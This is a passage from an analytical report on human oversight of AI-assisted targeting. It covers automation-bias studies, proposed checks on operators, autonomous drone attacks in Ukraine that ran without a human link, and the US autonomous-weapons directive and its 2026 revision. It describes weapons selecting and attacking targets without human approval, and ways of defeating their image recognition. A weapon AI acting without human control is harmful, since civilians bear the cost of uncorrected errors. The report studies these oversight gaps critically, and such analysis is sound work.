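The benefit of ratification depends on how many of the machine's false alarms the operator catches. Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, 80 hostile and 20 harmless, and the operator mistakenly rejects four of the hostile ones.

| | Harmless objects approved | Hostile objects approved | Share of approved targets that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 20 | 80 | 80% |
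| Operator catches a tenth of the false alarms | 18 | 76 | 81% |
| Operator catches half | 10 | 76 | 88% |
| Operator's errors are independent of the machine's | 2 | 76 | 97% |

An operator who catches a tenth of the machine's misidentifications spares two harmless objects and lets four hostile ones escape. A person has approved every attack, but the target list is hardly more accurate than before. An operator who catches half of the misidentifications prevents ten wrongful attacks, and the same four hostile objects escape.

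The bottom row assumes that an operator working alone would mistake 10% of harmless objects for hostile ones. If those mistakes were independent of the machine's, the operator would approve only 10% of the false alarms, or two of the 20. An operator this skilled who catches only half of the false alarms is therefore making many of the same mistakes as the machine.

When an operator and a machine make the same identification error, both may have relied on the same poor evidence, such as a blurred image. The machine's label may also have influenced the operator. Hiding the label would remove that influence, but an operator with a blurred image would still need a better picture or another sensor.

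*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments in which Carragher and Hancock gave people a simulated face recognition system to help them match faces. People did better with the system than without it, provided it was accurate enough. But even with its help, they never did as well as the system alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to correct its errors.

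### Recording a judgement first

Operators who record their own identification before seeing the machine's, as is commonly proposed, can still change a correct answer to a wrong one if they are allowed to revise it a few seconds later. This happened in both the robot experiments and the aircraft survey, where people gave their own answer first.

The operator's first answer, given before seeing the machine's label, is more useful if the attack is suspended whenever the two differ. Suppose the operator correctly calls 14 of the machine's 20 false alarms harmless. If the operator then sees the label and drops 58% of those objections, the rate at which Holbrook's students gave way, only about six remain. With the suspension rule, all 14 attacks would be suspended until somebody found new evidence.

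It would also delay attacks on hostile objects the operator had failed to recognise. An army planning strikes for the next day could accept that delay more easily than a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. Holbrook and colleagues suggest two milder measures, which are requiring the operator to think for a period before seeing the machine's advice, or showing the advice only when the operator asks for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust, although the participants' task was to plan healthy meals.

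### Showing the evidence

Operators can catch more errors if they see what the machine based its answer on. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with a task designed in consultation with Australian Defence. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with help from software that was right 75% of the time. They used its advice more accurately when the display showed how the software had made its calculations. Displaying the software's confidence did not help.

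One likely reason is that operators can use a confidence score to estimate how often the machine will be wrong, but not to find its mistakes. An operator who sees "90%" beside each of ten targets may expect one identification to be wrong, but still has to work out which one.

An explanation is useful only if people read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) assumed that participants would study every explanation in detail, but the data showed that this was wrong. Explanations also come from the data the machine used, so they would repeat an error like the outdated label on the school in Minab. The raw image or sensor track is therefore more useful for an independent check than the machine's explanation, provided the operator has the skill and time to interpret it.

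### Planting false targets

A military could insert known false targets into the operator's queue and count how many the operator rejects. None of the experiments described here tested this with weapons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the closest recommendation, which is to train overseers on cases known to be wrong and ensure that overriding the machine does not hurt their careers when their employer measures them by speed.

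There is indirect evidence that planted targets would keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software may therefore not solve the problem, since people may check a more accurate machine less. The finding also suggests that laboratory studies could underestimate automation bias, because the advice in the robot and aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and a weapon that inaccurate would probably never enter service.

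Planted targets would also let commanders estimate how often operators catch the machine's errors, which they currently cannot do. The estimate would be rough at first. If an operator rejected 10 of 20 planted targets, the true rate could plausibly be between about 27% and 73%. Operators might learn to recognise the fakes, in which case the test would overstate how many real errors they catch. The system would also need a reliable way to prevent a real attack when an operator approved a planted target.

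### Limiting the workload

The experiments only partly support giving each operator fewer targets to reduce time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people examining medical images with AI, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did increase their reliance on the AI and seems to have made the bias more harmful when it occurred.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* likewise found that people followed the machine most when they were most rushed. This helped them because the machine was better at the task than they were. They did not accept significantly more of its errors when rushed, but the machine made few errors.

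Fatigue may make people less aware of their mistakes before it makes them less accurate. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept active-duty US military personnel awake for more than 24 hours. They analysed results from 36 participants, who searched sonar images for undersea threats using software that highlighted possible targets. As participants tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence predicted less well whether they were right. A tired operator may therefore be less able to tell which targets need a second opinion. The study cannot show that the software prevented a decline in accuracy, because participants worked without it only while they were alert.

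### Volunteers in no danger

Most participants in the robot and aircraft experiments were civilians, and no mistake in any of these studies could kill anyone. Cadets and serving soldiers are better stand-ins for operators, but a simulation still leaves out fear, fatigue after weeks of fighting, pressure from superiors and knowledge of the local area. Some of these factors would make real operators perform worse than the volunteers, and others better.

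In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel decided whether to shoot at figures on a screen, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The threat made them respond faster and with less confidence, but it did not change how well they told friends from enemies. Unclear images made them worse at telling the two apart and more inclined to shoot, so they hit more enemies and more friends. The threat of a shock is much milder than combat, but the result suggests that poor evidence may matter more than fear.

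The aircraft experiments also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues could not measure the errors people make when a machine fails to raise an alarm, and they did not study teams, in which each person may assume that someone else has checked.

### How often unaided people are wrong

A machine's errors, and an operator's failure to catch them, matter less if people would make more mistakes without the machine. The 2025 article *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* treats this comparison as an empirical question and argues that rejecting autonomous weapons would be ethically problematic if they harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

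The Australian cadets made many errors without a machine's help. The study's statistical model implies that, with clear pictures and no label, they held fire only about a third of the time when the stranger produced a camera. They held fire more than 90% of the time in the videos with a phone, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers had staged the scene. Correct labels did not significantly improve either figure, and even a machine that recognised cameras perfectly would not have prevented the errors if the cadets ignored it.

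*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a real case from August 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they shot at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet.

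Ramos had the kind of corroboration that designers of human oversight usually ask for, but the snipers' and machine-gunners' reports may have been much less independent than they seemed. Both groups were apparently judging the same movement, and the intercepts had already led everyone to expect the enemy.

Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in ground combat. He argues that soldiers there have to infer intent from behaviour and context, whereas autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In his proposal, the person identifies the target and the machine checks for mistakes, which reverses the usual arrangement. The machine would need independent evidence as much as a human checker does. Software that relied on the snipers' reports would probably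 have confirmed them, but a signal showing where the other Rangers were might have stopped the shot.

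## Drones in Ukraine that choose a target after launch

An operator can check a machine's identification of a target only while in contact with the machine. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, and both have built drones that can finish an attack after losing contact. Public reports describe three arrangements, which differ in what a person has decided before the drone loses contact.

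| What the operator decides | When the last human decision falls | Whether anyone can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Which object to attack; software then follows it | When the operator hands the chosen object to the software | Only while the link works, and only if the design allows it |
| Which area or site to attack; software picks the object | At launch, or at the latest when the link ends | Not after the link ends |
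| Whether to approve the final attack | Just before that attack | The operator can refuse; after approval, it depends on the link |

### An object chosen before the link fails

A Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, a village in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, describes how a Ukrainian pilot attacked the team twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming stopped both. A second pilot, who uses the name Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a company run by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lipa selected the target and pressed a button, and the software took control. The crew lost contact during the approach, but the drone kept correcting its course and speed until it hit the target. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt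 any soldiers, or whether Lipa could have called off the attack while the link still worked.

Here people had judged what the building was and decided to attack it. The software only had to keep recognising the same object, which is fairly easy with a warehouse. It is harder with a lorry that drives behind some trees just before a similar lorry comes out, because the software might then follow the wrong one. Without a link, nobody could correct it. So even in this arrangement, the software carries out Sari's last step in verifying a target, which is to confirm that the object about to be hit is the one people judged.

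Under most definitions, the Bumblebee would still not be an autonomous weapon system, because a person selected the target. Outlook India (2026) states more generally that resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone autonomous. The manufacturer has counted more than 1,000 Bumblebee combat missions.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which people chose only an area. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. The drones then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched the area and attacked what their software recognised. The operators received no video and could not intervene.

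This is pre-authorisation, as with Phalanx, except that the permitted targets included people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed." If that is literally true, the software only had to recognise a person or a vehicle, and the response was the same whatever the label. Toggweiler's Swiss report *Ukraine* notes that nobody has said whether the drones could tell friend from foe. If they could not, the only judgement that the targets were hostile came from whoever drew the area's boundaries.

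The evidence for the deaths is thin. Crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and Kokhanovskyy described what they found as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Later articles that report two, or at least two, dead soldiers seem to rely on that remark. There is no recording of the attack. Toggweiler adds that Kokhanovskyy was not present and that the Ukrainian military did not comment. Dead soldiers and wrecked lorries are common near a front line, so finding them afterwards is weak evidence that the attack was responsible unless somebody had inspected the same ground shortly before.

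Even if the drones caused all of this damage, two soldiers and a lorry would account for only three of the ten, assuming each drone hit a separate target. The others may have struck the same targets, crashed, or hit something that nobody has described. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy thinks Ukraine should relax its rules on autonomous attacks, so he has an interest in the story. His account is still more specific than the best-known earlier case. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody confirmed any deaths.

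### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* quotes the regional governor as saying the attacks had been going on since the morning. At one station a drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The authorities revised the casualty figures several times that day. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) gives one of their counts as two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

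The New York Times later reported that the drone had selected its final target without a pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, flying in a group of about six.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
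| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them by radio | Whether software chose a target or only flew to a set point |
| A small Nvidia computer held images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures | The same question |
| The computer's code showed which kinds of object to attack | The drone could choose an object when it arrived | Whether it had chosen one before it crashed |

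The code is the most important of these findings because it included a list of targets, which a drone flying only to programmed coordinates would not need. Radio silence alone would not show that the drone chose its own target, since a drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable is also radio-silent. From the code, investigators inferred that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to find something like a propane tank there.

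The evidence that Russia was flying drones of this kind over Zaporizhzhia is strong, but the account of this particular flight depends on officials from one side of the war. Ukrainian officials said they had read the computer of the drone that killed the three people. The wreckage they showed reporters came from two other drones, however, and the newspaper's article does not show wreckage from the one that hit the city. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the reporters' photographs were its Jetson Orin model. Russia has not confirmed that the drones choose targets.

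The drone also seems to have missed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that it missed its presumed target. On the day of the strike, officials said a drone had hit the station's grounds. If the AI drone did miss, the immediate cause of the deaths was a failure to avoid an obstacle, and nothing suggests that the software mistook people for a tank.

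Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", though that phrase is accurate only for the end of the flight.

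People had chosen petrol stations as targets long before. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that Russian forces destroyed more than 150 in three months with a different drone, the Geran-2. By late July the total was around 200, according to a regional councillor cited in Kyiv Independent's *Last gas station between Kharkiv, Poltava destroyed* (2026).

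### A correctly recognised gas tank

Even if the drone had cleared the building and its software had correctly recognised a propane tank, that classification would not have settled whether attacking the tank was lawful.

Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Software trained to find fuel tanks could give the same label to a tank at a military depot and one at a petrol station, since the two may look alike on camera. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A fuel tank that supplies army lorries may therefore qualify, while one that supplies local motorists normally does not.

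Even if the propane tank had been a military objective, somebody would have had to weigh the harm to the people around it. Correctly identifying the tank is a reason for extra caution, because burning propane can kill people whom the drone's own explosive would not reach. During the approach, nobody could consider whether the tank was a military objective or weigh the harm to people nearby. The designers could have programmed the drone to turn away if its camera detected people, similar to what Galliott and Scholz propose for protected symbols, but no account of the wreckage mentions such a rule.

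Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that this gap makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, but the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Once a drone has lost its link, people can be held responsible only for what they did before launch. He wants a treaty to address this. Others reply that commanders who launch such weapons are already responsible for them, including for failing to take precautions.

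His argument is weaker for the petrol station than for the test near Bakhmut. The operators in Zaporizhzhia sent the drone to a particular civilian business, and they didn't need a video link to know that drivers and staff were likely to be there. A prosecutor could therefore concentrate on the order to attack the station and on what the people who gave it knew, though identifying them may be difficult. The argument is stronger when a commander sends a drone to a military depot and it kills a visitor who arrived after launch. Nobody involved in the attack would have seen the visitor, so the case would depend on what the commander could have foreseen.

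Live video would not necessarily have saved the people at the station either, because it helps only if the pilot and the commander want to spare people. In early July, RegioNews also carried a report that Russian forces had deliberately hit a car carrying civilians in the Donetsk region with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by video.

### The case for continuing without a link

The military case is clear from Borysivka, where two drones failed and the one that could continue without its pilot succeeded. If jamming let only two in ten ordinary drones reach their targets, a crew would need five on average for each hit. If software that can finish the approach raised that rate to seven in ten, the crew would need only about 1.4. Every failed attempt also warns the enemy and gives them time to move or shoot back. The equipment is cheap, since versions of Nvidia's computer start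 at $249.

The argument also has a humanitarian version. A jammed drone still carries its explosive and may come down on a house. A drone that follows a chosen military target to the end could be safer for the people nearby than one that falls at random.

But these arguments mostly support letting software follow an object that a person has already chosen. An army needs further reasons to let software choose the target, such as jamming that begins before any pilot can see the target, or having more drones than pilots. Russia may have both reasons in Zaporizhzhia, since it launched the drones in waves. Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, argues that human control is still both more effective and more ethical at this stage of the war. The test near Bakhmut cannot show whether human control is more effective, because nobody has compared its results with what ten piloted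 drones would have achieved.

Defenders who can no longer interrupt the link can try to mislead the software. In Zaporizhzhia they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and hung about 240 miles of netting against drones. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview about the spread of AI guidance, also discusses dummy targets. A disguise may protect a tank but not the people beside it, because a drone that finds no match might crash where it is or hit the next most similar object, depending on how its designers programmed it. A convincing dummy in an empty field would be safer, if the drone gets close enough to detect it.

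### What can change before impact

The main objection to attacking without a link is that people may enter the area after a human last looked at it. This risk depends on how long the drone flies unsupervised and how busy the area is.

Suppose cars arrive at a petrol station at random, one every two minutes on average, and each stays for five minutes. An operator looks at the station, sees no cars and loses the link.

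| Time between the last look and impact | Chance that at least one car is there at impact |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8% |
| 1 minute | 39% |
| 5 minutes or more | 92% |

After five minutes, the operator's observation that the station was empty is no longer useful, because any car there at impact will have arrived since. A pilot who chooses the tank and loses contact ten seconds before impact takes a much smaller risk than one who launches a drone from ten minutes away, even if both use the same software and both saw an empty station.

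Planners can use the same calculation to work out that somebody will almost certainly be there, even though they cannot predict which driver, so it is harder to claim afterwards that nobody could have known. At a fuel depot that receives one lorry every five hours, the chance of a new arrival in ten minutes would be about 3%. A commander with good information about the traffic could reasonably treat the two attacks differently before launch.

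There may have been few civilians near Bakhmut, but in ten minutes a person on foot can walk about 800 metres, into or out of the search area. A Ukrainian patrol could have entered, or a Russian soldier could have been wounded or tried to surrender. An operator with video might have noticed any of this. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that when a drone attacks in an area nobody can observe, it may be impossible to find out even afterwards what the drone detected.

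A second, piloted drone could watch the area, but its pilot could stop the attack only if some signal still reached the attacking drones.

### Approval before the final attack

Ukraine's official position is that a person must identify and confirm the target, although AI may help with every earlier step. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 21st Separate Unmanned Systems Regiment told New Scientist that his unit's drones can lock on to targets and steer themselves over the last metres, but do not select and attack targets without an operator. His unit did not take part in the 2024 test.

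Reports differ on what the ban covers. Главком describes it as a ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, whereas Tom's Hardware describes it as applying to attacks on people. The difference matters for the tests in Crimea, since an attack on an unattended fuel tank would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Kokhanovskyy said that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban.

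The word "final" is also ambiguous. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June that new-generation interceptor drones need an operator to select the target and give the command to attack, but can then guide themselves. That is close to what Lipa did at Borysivka. A stricter rule would require approval at the end of the approach, when the operator has the latest picture. This would protect people who had just arrived, but the drone would need a working link until then, so an enemy could again stop the attack by jamming.

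Operators may also have only seconds to approve each attack. Kokhanovskyy's company is developing ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptor drones that fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour. РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* reports that the battery will need only two people, and that an operator will give the final command for each attack. Suppose 64 attacking drones approach at 180 kilometres an hour, and the battery launches all its interceptors when the attackers are 21 kilometres away. The two groups would meet after two minutes. Each operator would have 32 targets to approve, with less than four seconds for each.

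That may be acceptable when the targets are Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends in large numbers, because they have no crew and a mistake would usually waste only an interceptor. But the company also intends ALITA to attack helicopters, which have crews and may be Ukrainian. An operator approving a target every four seconds would have little chance of noticing that one of the 32 targets was a friendly helicopter, unless the system set it aside for a longer check.

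## United States policy: Directive 3000.09 and its revision

United States policy has no direct counterpart to Ukraine's official rule that a person must confirm the target. US forces may use weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves if the weapons meet the conditions in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. It first issued the directive in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another revision, due by early September.

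### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

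| Class | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | AMRAAM air-to-air missile | The pilot picks a particular aircraft and the missile homes in on it |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Phalanx in automatic mode | The software picks the object, but the crew can override it |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Harpy drone, if nobody can call it back | The software picks a radar that nobody had located |

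The directive defines selecting a target as identifying it for engagement, which combines classification with part of the response decision. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to detect, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The operator must choose which targets to engage, but may base that choice entirely on the machine's label. By this definition, the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was working semi-autonomously, because the crew launched the missile.

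A specific group could be one formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. A weapon permitted to attack a whole class of objects is therefore autonomous. The classification is less clear when operators select a place, as at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. "Autonomous" fits the text better in that case because the operators had apparently selected only the site, though a lawyer could argue that the station's tanks form a specific group, which would make the Russian drone semi-autonomous.

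Homing missiles raise a similar problem. The directive classes a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics "maximize the probability" that its seeker will detect only the targets they selected, but it sets no minimum for that probability. Suppose the best available tactics in a crowded sky still leave a 30% chance that the seeker will also detect an airliner. The users have maximised the probability at 70%, so the missile still counts as semi-autonomous, although the law of war might forbid the shot.

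### What the directive asks of people

The directive requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Its glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to exercise this judgment just before the weapon fires. A captain who decides when to switch Phalanx to automatic may satisfy the rule without seeing any target. American diplomats have preferred this phrase to "meaningful human control" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

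The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement, since it defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further approval and explains how to get permission to build them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary on the 2012 version, pointed out that the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version did not change this. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without violating the directive.

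A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a drone that searches for two and a half hours could comply if its commander meant it to search for that long. A drone that loses its radio link may continue inside its area, but it would have to stop if it drifted out, because it could not get operator input.

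The directive also requires the display to distinguish the operator's actions from the weapon's, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators need this information to control the weapon, but it does not show whether the system has labelled the target correctly. Another requirement calls for data sources that staff can audit and explain. These could help an operator check a label if the designers put the data on the screen and not only in a log.

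### How much testing is enough

The policy relies heavily on testing. Engineers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour and check that they can quickly reprogram the software with new data. If they later change the software, they must test whether its critical safety features still work. The armed forces must also monitor whether new surroundings require more tests. These rules partly address Colijn and Podar's worry that the conditions of a war come to differ from those in which engineers tested the weapon.

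The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. It assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Proving a very low error rate is expensive. To be 95% confident that a weapon mislabels fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 representative flights without a single error, nearly three-quarters as many as the coalition flew in the whole Iraq war of 2003. Simulated flights cost much less, but their results apply only to conditions that the simulation reproduces, and its programmers might not have anticipated a case such as a Tornado with a failed transponder.

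Recent evidence suggests that monitoring after deployment is a weak point. The GAO, Congress's auditors, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials for three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. Officials for four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

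The GAO checked projects against a 2021 memo, which is not binding in the way the directive is. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The survey therefore doesn't show that any weapon violated the directive, but it casts doubt on whether the Pentagon has the staff to do the monitoring the directive requires.

### Senior review and who escapes it

The under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before troops may use it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again. The Department of Defense requires these officials to verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that tests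 have shown commanders and operators can exercise judgement over it. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The public knows little about how often weapons go through senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or perhaps the exemptions covered everything the services wanted to build. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department was still saying little about these reviews after the 2023 rewrite.

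The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend against attacks arriving very fast or in numbers too large for a crew to handle one at a time. The weapon must protect a staffed base, a crewed ship or vehicle, or a deployed drone, and it must engage equipment rather than people. Phalanx qualifies when it defends a warship against missiles, as does a Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode. Such weapons are exempt only from the senior review and still need testing, a legal review and an appropriate level of human judgement.

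The exemption relies on the weapon and its crew to tell missiles from aircraft, which Patriot units twice failed to do in 2003. The text also doesn't explicitly limit targets to uncrewed equipment, so a crewed fast boat or helicopter might qualify.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, points out that Aegis and Patriot follow explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards. Modern software is instead trained on examples, and engineers cannot reliably predict how it will treat unfamiliar ones. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, not its type of software. The Navy could therefore replace Phalanx's rules with a trained model and still avoid the senior review, as long as the gun's use stayed the same.

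Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review too, unless they also have an autonomous mode. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to a target that people had selected, so a senior review would not have examined the outdated label in the database.

### For and against a flexible standard

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft survey, was the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 rewrite. In an interview quoted by CSIS, he called the original directive's method "a very responsible approach". The argument for the directive's word "appropriate" is that the time available and the harm at stake vary too much for a single rule. Reviewers can accept advance permission for a gun that has ten seconds to stop a missile, but require individual approval for each attack by a drone that searches a road for lorries. If every engagement needed approval, either ships would lose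 a useful defence or their crews would learn to approve without checking.

Outsiders have almost no way to tell when the Pentagon has broken such a standard. If the three officials approved a drone that had no link to an operator and searched a town for soldiers, a critic could call the level of judgement inappropriate, and the officials could simply disagree. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense were more favourable. They liked the clearer procedure, with its flow chart and a new working group to advise on reviews, but did not think the rewrite had imposed major new limits.

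Some of the criticism concerns wording. Human Rights Watch noted that the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon dropped "human" before "operator". This probably matters little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated and complains that there is no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons".

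A more serious complaint is that the definitions make people think of munitions, when software far from the munition may choose the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that "autonomous weapon system" should cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including a program that commands a fleet of drones. Suppose such a program picks 50 vehicles and sends a drone to attack each one. An engineer who looked at a single drone might call it semi-autonomous because it attacks only its assigned vehicle, even though no person selected any of the vehicles. The existing definition rules out this reading because an operator must be a person, but only if reviewers examine the program and the drones together.

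The proposal would not cover software like Lavender, which only recommends targets. It also argues against delay, saying that Russia is learning from every autonomous attack in Ukraine, that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", and that US forces should start experimenting in their own exercises now. An exercise would be a good place to measure how often a program mislabels vehicles, because the organisers know what every vehicle is.

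### The changes of 2026

The April 2026 targeting doctrine foresees AI that initiates actions under human monitoring. Its new chapter on the future of targeting goes further, and NDTV quotes it as saying that fast wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. Although it is unclassified, the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

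The doctrine is a forecast and does not authorize building such weapons. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that selects and engages targets while a person only watches is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Any use outside the exemptions, such as bombing vehicles behind enemy lines, would need senior review. But if the AI only initiates earlier steps, such as adding names to a target list, and an officer then approves the attack, the weapon remains semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

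Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and requires a review every year after that. It gives little detail about what should change. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up the use of AI and removing unnecessary barriers.

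The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it as needed. This resembles a veto more than ratification. An operator who learns through monitoring that a missile has hit an airliner can correct the system before its next engagement but can't undo the strike. The memorandum neither mentions "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor tells the Pentagon to delete the phrase.

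Web and news searches on 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no revised directive. The searches did not include the Pentagon's list of issuances, and the department may have finished a version without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the only public guide to the policy. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon in June about the dangers of a hurried revision. He asked how it would protect troops and allies if the new rules shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

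The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to develop the forces that would use these weapons. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

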